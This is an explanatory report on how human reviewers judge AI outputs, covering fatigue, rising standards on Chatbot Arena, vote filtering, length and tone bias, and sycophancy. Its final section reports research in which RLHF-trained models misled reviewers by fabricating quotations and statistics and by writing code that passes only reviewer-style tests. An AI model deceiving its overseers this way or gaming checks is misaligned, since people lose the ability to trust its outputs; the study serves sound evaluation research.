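Some reviewers may save effort by repeatedly pressing the same button. This creates a position effect if the button is "A is better". If they keep pressing "tie", fewer votes name a winner, and the models' scores move closer together on leaderboards that count ties as half-wins.

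Fatigue, haste and changing standards are hard to detect from speed, because practice also makes reviewers faster. A reviewer who takes 60 seconds per pair in the first hour and 40 in the third may have learned what to look for or may have started skimming. To find out, an evaluator has to check whether the later verdicts are worse, for example by measuring agreement with other reviewers or by planting errors and seeing whether the reviewer still catches them.

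### Evidence from long annotation jobs

The largest reported drop in quality comes from a task in which people labeled one text at a time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, by the feeling they expressed. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of 500. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured by a form of kappa that treats all labels as equally likely by chance. With five labels, this means raw agreement fell from about 94% to 68%.

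The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often, but this is weak evidence of fatigue. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with the clearest increase in two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labeling on autopilot. However, randomly ordered labels with the dataset's overall mix would produce runs of about 1.6. In a batch with 50% neutral, 40% negative and 10% positive tweets, runs would average 1.7 even if the students read every tweet carefully.

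Timing predicted agreement much better. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They also note that later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, so the students spread their work over more days.

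The software hid the students' labels from one another, but students who were going through the same tweets at the same time may have been sitting together and talking. If so, their conversations inflated the early agreement, and fatigue explains less of the decline.

The students' labeling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the biggest drop came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after the students' pace had leveled off.

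In another experiment, people slowed down. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAIN-OF-TALKERS (COTALK)*, asked beginners to describe images aloud and counted the objects and attributes they mentioned:

| Round of about ten minutes | Images described | Details per second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.14 |
| Second | 8 | 0.46 |
| Third | 9 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 6 | 0.25 |

The jump after the first round looks like an effect of practice, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the later decline may be due to fatigue. But the last round had only six images, so a few difficult ones could have caused much of the decline. Describing an image also differs from choosing between two answers, where a tired person can speed up by reading less.

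Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) found in *Error Span Annotation* that people checking translations for errors became 0.17 seconds faster with each passage under one method and 0.20 seconds faster under another. Over 100 passages, that adds up to 17 to 20 seconds, a large change when the typical passage took 34 or 49 seconds. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the change to learning. They had also planted nonsense in some of the translations, and comparing how often annotators caught it early and late in the job would be a good test of that explanation.

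### Five hours of comparing stories

The most relevant evidence on fatigue comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), because its reviewers compared pairs of AI outputs. Seven students each read 60 pairs of short stories and answered six questions about each pair, including which story they preferred overall. They took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, or about five hours each, and had a week to finish.

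The researchers plotted each student's pace over the 60 pairs and found it stable. In a survey afterwards, three of the seven students said they had felt fatigued. One thought the fatigue would have changed their answers, and the other two said "maybe".

A stable pace suggests stable attention but doesn't prove it, since the Setswana students' agreement fell after their pace had settled. Two story readers made the same choice only 53.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers point to recurring patterns in what individual readers valued, which suggests real differences in taste, though they accept that fatigue may have contributed. They could check whether agreement declined by comparing each reader's first and last 20 pairs.

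Together, these studies show that people's pace and consistency can change over a long job, but not how many preference judgments a person can make before their verdicts get worse.

### When reviewers ask a chatbot

A tired or hurried reviewer can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. A platform that records only clicks will count that verdict as a human vote. The reviewer may look careful, because the copying takes time and the chatbot can easily spot an off-topic answer.

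If many reviewers do this, they introduce a shared error, because chatbots tend to have similar preferences. The story study shows how large the difference from human preferences can be. Its researchers had a group of AI models score the same stories. On the pairs by two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3, the human readers preferred R1's story 42.9% of the time, while the AI judges gave R1 the higher average score in 19 of 20 pairs. If 20% of the votes had come from those judges, R1's share would have been

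0.8 × 0.429 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.533

R1 would have gone from losing to winning. About one copied vote in seven would have been enough.

This is only an illustration. The AI judges scored each story separately on five qualities, but a reviewer would probably ask a chatbot which of two stories is better overall. Most of the judges were also older models, and a current chatbot might agree with people more often. With only 20 pairs, the readers' preference for V3 could have been due to chance.

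Disabling copy and paste would make a chatbot less convenient to use, but graders could still photograph the screen. Professional graders may also have good reasons to use AI, such as looking up a regulation. Evaluators can allow this, ask graders to report it, and check whether verdicts differ between those who used AI and those who didn't. Evaluators who claim that human experts prefer a model's work should at least forbid graders from asking an AI which output is better.

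### Rising standards on Arena

Over months, reviewers may change their minds about what counts as a good answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena using only models that had stayed the same. Some were dated versions that companies had promised not to update, such as gpt-4-0613, and others were open models with fixed weights. Between May 2023 and August 2024, visitors cast 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of these models.

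The researchers compared each pair of models with itself at different times, so the arrival of better models couldn't affect the result. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both mid-2023 and 2024 to compare the two periods directly. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

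The rise wasn't perfectly steady. Fifteen months at 1.71 points a month would add about 26 points, but the total increase in the month-by-month estimates was 17.8. Part of that increase came from a jump in the last week of data, when traffic also surged. Gradually rising standards don't explain that jump, though excluding the week lowers the estimated rise only to 1.56 points a month.

Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

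Visitors' choices between two answers were more stable. When visitors picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about 66.5% of the time, with no upward or downward trend. The 95% confidence interval allows for a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over the period. The 2023 results are less clear. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and had only partly recovered by December. The evidence that comparisons stay stable while absolute standards rise therefore comes mainly from 2024.

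### Did the same people become harsher?

More "both are bad" votes could also mean that visitors were asking harder questions, that companies had changed how they ran the models, or that different people were voting. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on narrower sets of votes to test these explanations:

| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
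| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Pairs of models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| The same voter identifier over at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same identifier judging the same pair of models at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each identifier's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The share rose in every case, even among people casting their first vote on the site, so tiredness from judging earlier pairs can't be the whole explanation.

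The site derived each voter's identifier from a network address, which weakens the evidence about individual voters. Everyone in an office may share one address, while one person may use several at home, at work and on a phone. An apparent change in one voter could therefore be a change in who was using the connection, and a "first" vote could come from a regular visitor with a new address. The result for the same identifier and pair is also based on only 11,642 votes.

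The data also can't fully rule out harder questions as a cause of the rise. The researchers had labels for each prompt's language, subject and difficulty, but not its text. Visitors who had learned what chatbots could do may have asked for things just beyond the models' ability, and the labels may have missed this. Still, adjusting for the labels and the length of the conversation lowered the estimate only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, so unrecorded differences in the prompts would have to matter far more than the recorded ones to explain the whole rise.

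If the voters did change, they may have come to expect more from an acceptable answer or become better at noticing faults in it. A developer would want to know which, because in the second case the answers already had those faults before voters noticed them.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a strong answer makes the next pair look worse. Arena chooses which models appear, so a voter's previous pair was strong or weak largely by chance. When the better model in that pair was rated 100 points higher, the chance of a "both are bad" vote on the next pair fell by 0.11 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Voters' standards seem to shift with experience over a longer period rather than in response to the pair they just saw.

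### How unchanged models can correct the drift

Harsher standards can shrink a model's lead on a leaderboard even if nobody changes their mind about which model is better. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins 66.5% of the decisive votes, and ties always make up 19% of all votes. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of the total, and the leaderboard counts both these and ties as half a win for each model, the stronger model's lead shrinks from about 76 Elo points to 67. Leaving both kinds of vote out of the ranking avoids this problem.

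An evaluator who wants to track how many answers people reject can use unchanged models as a reference. The method works as follows:

1. Keep some unchanged models in the arena.
2. Measure how the share of "both are bad" votes on their pairs changes each month.
3. Subtract that change from the share for the model of interest.

For example, if a model's rejection rate rises from 16% to 24% while the rate for unchanged pairs rises by 7 points, only 1 point of the increase is specific to that model.

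Chen and colleagues tried this correction on 18 unchanged models, using only pairs that didn't include the model being corrected. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, three did, and the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

The correction removes any change that affects all the models alike, whether it comes from stricter voters or harder prompts, so it works even if the researchers are wrong about the cause. But it can't show whether an old model still meets people's needs. If users now expect a chatbot to handle a 50-page contract, a model that fails at this has become less useful to them, and the uncorrected rejection rate is the better measure. Publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rates would show the difference.

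The same drift affects training data. An "acceptable" label may reflect a lower standard in 2023 than in 2024, so developers who combine labels from both years should record the dates. Choices between two answers seem safer to combine, at least on the evidence from 2024.

### Session limits, shuffling and repeated pairs

Limiting how long reviewers work is an obvious precaution against fatigue, but the evidence doesn't show what the limit should be. A limit also can't stop reviewers' standards from rising over several months.

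Shuffling the pairs separately for each reviewer takes little effort and is more informative than using one fixed order. If everyone judges the same 60 pairs in the same order, tiredness always affects the same pairs at the end. If those pairs happen to feature a model whose answers look tidy, tired reviewers who go by appearance will favor it and bias the ranking. With a separate order for each person, every pair gets some early and some late verdicts, and evaluators can compare the two to measure the effect of fatigue directly.

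Repeating a few pairs shows whether reviewers are consistent. Kocmi and colleagues asked translation annotators to redo their work two months later. With the newer of the two methods, the correlation between an annotator's first and second scores was only 0.40. These scores were for single translations and may be less stable than preferences, but they show that even paid annotators can be inconsistent. However, each repeat takes time that a reviewer could have spent on a new pair.

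### What vote filters catch and what they discard

When an arena's organizers can't control how people work, they have to decide afterwards which votes to trust. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a blind arena at a conference and online to compare chatbots that AI agents had trained. They rejected votes cast too quickly for the person to have read both answers, and rejected every vote from a browser if most of its votes were too quick. They also removed what they call "noisy votes". They kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%).

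RSI Arena also included attention checks, in which one of the two answers was off topic. Voters passed 100 out of 102. The other filters removed almost a quarter of the ordinary votes, so the checks were probably easy enough to pass while skimming. Someone who only glances at the answers can reject a pancake recipe offered as advice on nosebleeds, but may not notice that an otherwise sensible answer says to tilt the head the wrong way.

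Harder checks can exclude careful people. When Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of a translation with random words, annotators gave the damaged version a lower score than the original 86% of the time. An evaluator who gave each annotator five such checks and dismissed anyone who failed one would keep only 47% of them (0.86⁵), assuming failures are independent. It would be fairer to look for people who fail much more often than their colleagues.

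Minimum reading times have a similar problem. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, one reader took a median of 108 seconds per pair of stories. Each story was about 450 words, so this reader must have read more than 500 words a minute to finish both. At 236 words a minute, an average that Shen and colleagues cite, a pair would take almost four minutes. A filter based on that average would have removed most of this reader's judgments.

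The researchers kept this reader's judgments because the reader was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Leaving this person out also changed the overall results by only 2 to 4 points. That isn't much reassurance, since leaving out someone who chose at random would have changed the overall preference rate by less than 1 point. The reader's choices in one part of the study are better evidence that they weren't clicking at random. They preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's in 16 of 20 pairs, and someone choosing at random would pick GPT-5 that often less than 1% of the time.

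Filters can also affect some models more than others. A voter may reject a long answer after one sentence because it answers the wrong question. A filter that requires enough time to read every word will discard that vote, although the voter had a good reason to stop. Models that write long, bad answers would then lose less often than they should.

Even when the discarded votes don't favor any model, removing them helps only if enough of them were careless. Coin-flip votes hide a real lead, but throwing out honest votes increases the margin of error. If a filter discards a share d of all votes, and every careless vote is a coin flip that the filter catches, it makes a real lead easier to detect only when the careless share of the discarded votes is more than roughly

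(1 − √(1 − d)) / d

RSI Arena discards 23% of its votes, so a little over half of those would have to be random for filtering to help. The case for filtering is stronger if careless voters share a habit such as picking the longer answer.

Evaluators should therefore choose their filters before they see which models benefit, and publish the ranking with and without the discarded votes. If a model leads only after filtering, they should also report what share of the votes for its opponents the filter removed.

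## Length, formatting, tone and flattery

A hurried reviewer can see at a glance which of two answers is longer, tidier or more confident, but checking which is more accurate takes time. A writer can change length, formatting and tone without making the content more correct. If many reviewers judge by these features, they make the same errors.

### Why reviewers go by appearance

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how different errors affect people's ratings of AI outputs. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of error in the outputs, and another group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Workers also agreed more about refusals than about factual errors, which take knowledge or research to spot (0.94 compared with 0.64, on a measure of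 agreement that corrects for chance).

Hosking and colleagues also included some answers to the wrong question. Workers marked these as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a quick overall impression, which then influences their other judgments.

Judging by appearance can still be sensible. Numbered steps make instructions easier to follow, and an answer that covers three possible causes of a rash is often longer and more useful than one that covers only the first. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, a reviewer who has no time to read and always picks the longer one will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But all reviewers who follow this rule will be wrong about the same 40% of pairs.

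### How often people choose the longer answer

In the seven-language comparisons by Mikhailov and colleagues, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and AI judges chose it 64.9% of the time. On overall quality, AI judges and people hardly differed when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length. When one answer was at least twice as long, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

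Length and content varied together, as Mikhailov and colleagues point out, so the 60.2% doesn't show that people like length for its own sake. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the longest answers on average in all six languages other than English. In Norwegian, its answers averaged 395 words, compared with 137 for Claude's. Anyone who preferred GPT-4o-mini's answers for reasons other than length would still often have chosen the longer answer.

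Wedgwood and colleagues found that users of a Reddit forum for academic questions tended to prefer concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favored longer, more formal ones.

### How style control works

To separate a liking for long answers from a liking for the models that write them, analysts can add length to the Bradley-Terry model, much as they can add position. This is called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group behind Chatbot Arena, gives the method. When model i meets model j,

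P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j + γz)))

As before, b_i and b_j are the models' strengths. The new term z measures how much longer model i's answer is, and γ (gamma) is the effect of length on the vote. To get z, LMSYS starts with

(length_i − length_j) / (length_i + length_j)

and counts length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Dividing by the total makes the same difference count for more between short answers. A 40-token answer against a 20-token one scores 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 scores only 0.02.

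LMSYS then normalizes this ratio but doesn't explain how. The calculations below assume that it used the usual method, which is to divide the ratio by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between battles. A value of z = 1 then means that model i's answer is longer by one standard deviation.

Suppose model X wins 60% of its decisive votes against model Y, which is a lead of 70 Elo points. X's answers are always one standard deviation longer than Y's, and γ is 0.249, the value LMSYS found for Chatbot Arena. Length then accounts for

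0.249 × 400 / ln(10) ≈ 43 Elo points

With length held equal, X's lead shrinks from 70 points to 27, and its expected win rate falls from 60% to about 54%.

As with position, analysts can estimate γ only if the difference in length varies between battles. If two models meet many times, for example, analysts can check whether each model wins more often when its answer is unusually long compared with the other's.

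The adjustment changed Chatbot Arena's 2024 ranking considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Length held equal | Length and formatting held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

LMSYS reports changes in rank but not in score, and several models tied for sixth place, so the table doesn't show how much the adjustment helped or hurt each model.

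SciArena has since used the same method to measure the effects of style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control for a rival leaderboard.

### The effect of length in four arenas

Zhao and colleagues compare SciArena's length coefficient with those of three other arenas. The last two columns convert each coefficient into the advantage that an answer one standard deviation longer would have if both models were equally strong:

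| Arena | γ for length | Longer answer's win rate | Advantage in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena (scientific literature) | 0.141 | 53.5% | 24 |
| Chatbot Arena (general chat) | 0.25 | 56.2% | 43 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 0.27 | 56.7% | 47 |
| Search Arena (answers from web searches) | 0.33 | 58.2% | 57 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena's votes have less length bias and are more reliable. Its reviewers included trained researchers, who may well be harder to impress with length. But if each arena divides length differences by its own standard deviation, the coefficients also depend on how much answer lengths vary. SciArena gives both models the same question and the same 30 extracts from papers, and all its answers are fairly long. If their lengths are unusually similar, one standard deviation is a smaller difference there than on Chatbot Arena, and equally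 biased reviewers would produce a smaller coefficient. A fair comparison of the reviewers would measure the effect of the same change on every arena, such as doubling an answer's length.

The preference on Chatbot Arena barely changed as newer models arrived. The coefficient was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, when the analysts also controlled for emojis and emotional tone.

### Formatting

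Formatting has a much smaller effect than length. LMSYS counted lists, headers and bold text in each answer and estimated their effects with and without length in the model:

| Feature | γ with length held equal | γ without length in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

The estimated effect of lists is more than three times as large when the analysis leaves out length, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. With length held equal, a one-standard-deviation lead in lists adds about 5 Elo points, and the same lead in all three features adds about 13, which is still enough to reorder closely matched models.

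These averages may hide strong preferences in both directions. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, finds that tastes on LMArena vary mainly over style, including readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. If some reviewers like bullet points and others dislike them, their votes can cancel out in γ, just as preferences for the left and right positions can cancel out in the position term.

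### Enthusiasm and confidence

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emotional tone. An AI model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them and voted for the answer that did so well.

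Those win rates probably overstate the effect of tone, because they don't account for which models wrote the cheerful answers or how long those answers were. In the full model, the coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was almost zero. Some models still moved noticeably when LMArena controlled for style and tone together. Grok-3 fell, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, rose.

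A confident tone can make errors harder to notice. To test this, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowd workers then marked the errors in the answers. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

The workers missed some factual errors in every style, but they missed more in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without any instruction about tone, but the researchers' own check found that the cautious answers contained fewer.

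Besides changing the tone, the hidden instruction to be cautious tended to make answers shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. It also raised the share of requests the models refused from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the main results and compared the workers' marks with their own on the same kinds of answer, which deals with part of the problem. They acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased.

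The experiment shows that a confident tone makes errors harder to notice, but it doesn't show how many votes that tone wins. Assertiveness and overall ratings had a correlation of 0.68, which could mean that reviewers reward confidence or that they perceive good answers as more confident. The models, which included Llama 2, are long out of date. People may still trust confident answers as much as they did in 2023, but Arena's newer analysis can't confirm this because it measures cheerfulness rather than confidence.

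### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval by telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether reviewers encourage it. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then estimated how well each feature predicted the human choice with the others held equal.

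Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer reviewers preferred. Any one feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Going from 50% to 56% equals a gain of about 42 Elo points, similar to the effect of one standard deviation of length on Chatbot Arena. Reviewers also preferred truthful answers, so training on this data rewards models for both telling the truth and agreeing with the user, even though a model can't do both when the user is wrong.

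But agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it, from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In a check on 299 examples, the grader's labels for inappropriate agreement matched those of most human reviewers 92% of the time.

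| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. It won about 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, with annotators from five countries.

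Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The gaps are modest and often largest where agreement is appropriate. In HH-RLHF, for example, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships.

But their results for Chatbot Arena are more worrying than that summary. The gap there was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Suppose a visitor writes that they were right to read their partner's private messages, and one answer sympathizes while the other calls reading them a breach of trust. The visitor who needs correcting also votes on the answers. The gap also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high.

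The 23.4-point gap could rest on little more than 100 comparisons, the cutoff Bhattacharjee and colleagues use for reporting a category. The margin of error would then be about 13 points, which still leaves a clear preference for agreement. The gaps also don't control for length or model strength, so part of the preference may have been for something else about the more agreeable answers. In Community Alignment, the same category had a gap of −2.3 points, so reviewers there slightly preferred the answers that agreed less. Whether reviewers reward flattery therefore seems to depend on who they are, what they are judging and what they have been asked to do. A professional who grades answers to someone else's question has less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at the person who asked.

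Current models still give reviewers flattering answers to choose from. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on posts in which people described their own behavior. It found the models less critical when they replied to the person than when they judged the same behavior independently.

### Does style control remove bias or quality?

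The case for style control is strongest when a model can easily change a stylistic feature without improving its answers. Putting a title in bold doesn't make advice on nosebleeds safer, so it shouldn't raise a model's place in an accuracy ranking.

Length is harder to treat as purely a matter of style, because a longer answer may include an exception, a warning or a step that the shorter one leaves out. LMSYS acknowledges that length may correlate with quality, and gives the example of a reasoning problem where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The coefficient γ then includes the value of those steps, so style control would subtract that value from the score of any model that regularly shows its reasoning.

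Other evidence suggests that reviewers do value what longer answers contain. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored about 5,000 pairs of long answers on nine qualities and tested which ones predicted human preferences. Coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors, while conciseness and factual accuracy had a moderate influence. Conciseness would probably not help if readers wanted length for its own sake. But an AI model scored completeness and coherence, and if it gave longer answers higher marks, some of the effect credited to completeness was due to length.

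Zhao and colleagues examined 200 SciArena votes involving o3, the top-ranked model. They found that its strengths included more detailed explanations of the cited papers and broader coverage of the question. Both take extra words, but a researcher could reasonably want the added detail and coverage.

Two opposite mistakes are therefore possible. A ranking without style control can reward padding, and a ranking with it can penalize thoroughness.

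### How an experiment could settle it

To separate style from content, a researcher has to change one and hold the other fixed. For length, the test could work as follows:

1. Take an answer and write a longer version that repeats the same points without adding facts, examples or warnings.
2. Have someone who knows the subject check that the two versions make the same claims.
3. Pair each version with the same rival answer.
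4. Assign reviewers at random to see either the short version or the long one, and randomize which side it appears on.
5. Compare how often the two versions beat the rival.

Each reviewer should see only one version, because the padding would be obvious side by side. If the longer version raised the win rate from 50% to 56.2%, as Chatbot Arena's coefficient implies for one standard deviation, the experiment would need about 2,000 decisive votes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

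The result would show how much of the length effect to remove. If the extra words alone were worth 0.10 on the Bradley-Terry scale, instead of the full 0.249, they would account for only 17 points of X's 70-point lead in the earlier example. Removing those points would leave a lead of 53, whereas ordinary style control would leave 27.

The same design works for tone. A researcher could write two versions of an answer, one with "lean forward" and the other with "I think it may be best to lean forward," and keep every other instruction unchanged. To test whether tone hides mistakes, they could also write confident and hesitant versions of the wrong advice. If confident wording led reviewers to prefer the wrong advice to the right advice, it would clearly be misleading them. The hesitant wording must not reflect real uncertainty, since readers have good reason to prefer a confident answer if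 the evidence supports it.

Researchers already run tests like this on AI judges. Jahan and colleagues, for example, altered answers without changing their meaning and checked whether the judges' verdicts changed. LMSYS listed randomized trials on length and formatting as future work in 2024, and LMArena's 2025 analysis of tone was still observational. Yang and colleagues came closer to such a test by reversing which legal document in a pair was longer, but changing a document's length can also change what it covers.

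Even a careful experiment requires deciding what counts as content. An example that adds no new facts may help a beginner understand the answer, while an expert finds it tedious. Until such experiments exist, publishing rankings with and without style control gives a rough range. In the earlier example, X's lead after removing length bias would be between 27 and 70 points, provided its extra length didn't make its answers worse. If it did, and reviewers preferred them anyway, even 27 points would overstate its lead.

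## Whether reviewers can judge claims they cannot verify

Padding and a confident tone sway reviewers most when they can't tell whether the content is right. Some claims take only time to check, such as that a 40-page report puts sales growth at 8%. Others take expertise. Most people couldn't say whether a contract clause is enforceable, even with the relevant law in front of them. And nobody can yet check some claims about the future, such as that an untried research method will work.

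Agreement between reviewers doesn't show whether any of these claims are true. Reviewers can all miss the same figure or rely on the same outdated rule, and experts who agree that the research method will work are only making the same forecast, which could be wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge whether AI-written programs were correct. The reviewers' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other, but at only 0.49 with the results of a full set of tests. If their mistakes had been independent, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). They agreed far more than that because they were often wrong about the same programs.

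### An experiment with known answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model to win human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot, using two tasks with reference answers.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset in which three to five people with no time limit established each correct answer. The researchers kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program for a problem from APPS, a set of difficult coding exercises. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, about 34 on average.

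The researchers first trained models to imitate good answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the expected human approval of their answers. For reading, they tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. They had too few human judgments to train a task-specific reward model for programming. In a pilot, people checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests.

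New reviewers then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people (mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students) had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests. Reviewers earned more money for correct verdicts.

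| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models were barely more often correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which are written as percentages in the abstract. In relative terms, reviewers approved about 60% more of the wrong outputs in both cases.

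With the task-specific reward, reviewers choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, more than the 50% expected from guessing, even though they had the passage and a written argument. Training also seems to have made some correct answers harder to recognize. Wrong verdicts rose by 15.6 points, but approvals rose by only 6.0. If the model was right equally often before and after training, then as shares of all outputs, false approvals rose by 10.8 points and wrongful rejections by 4.8. In programming, almost all the extra errors were false approvals.

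Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the setup, made more errors when judging the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result. Reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lower effort doesn't explain the errors either.

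Wen and colleagues also trained models with the reference answers as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding what people approve of, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### How wrong answers became convincing

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. An argument might begin by supporting option A and end by supporting option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical errors less obvious.

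The model also invented evidence more convincingly after training. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, it supported its wrong answer with made-up quotations full of figures, including billions of dollars in benefits to national economies. A reviewer agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In other cases, the model quoted real fragments of the passage out of context, which could be hard to catch even for a reviewer who looked them up.

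The programming model learned to pass the kind of test that reviewers write. After training, its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, while before training they usually failed the first. In one example, the program from after training fooled the reviewer although it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the one from before training. The trained model's code was also more tangled, with fewer helper functions. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, so they were easier to mislead.

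### How far the result extends

Reviewers had three minutes per question in the reading task. A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,750 words, and a person reading 236 words a minute would get through about a fifth of it in that time. With half an hour per question, reviewers might have caught many more errors. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or compare reviewers of different ability, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the effect would shrink with more time or more able reviewers.

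The models were also small (about 7 billion parameters) and are now out of date. Current models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to find. In the programming part of the experiment, the reward came from two easy tests rather than human votes. This part therefore shows what happens when training targets a shortcut that reviewers take, but not that training on votes would lead a model to exploit the same shortcut.

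More importantly for preference judgments, each reviewer saw one output at a time. A second answer can alert a reviewer to a mistake. For example, a reviewer who reads both nosebleed answers knows that at least one is wrong, because they contradict each other. But the contradiction doesn't show which answer to believe, and if both answers make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Repeating the experiment with pairs would show how much a second answer helps.

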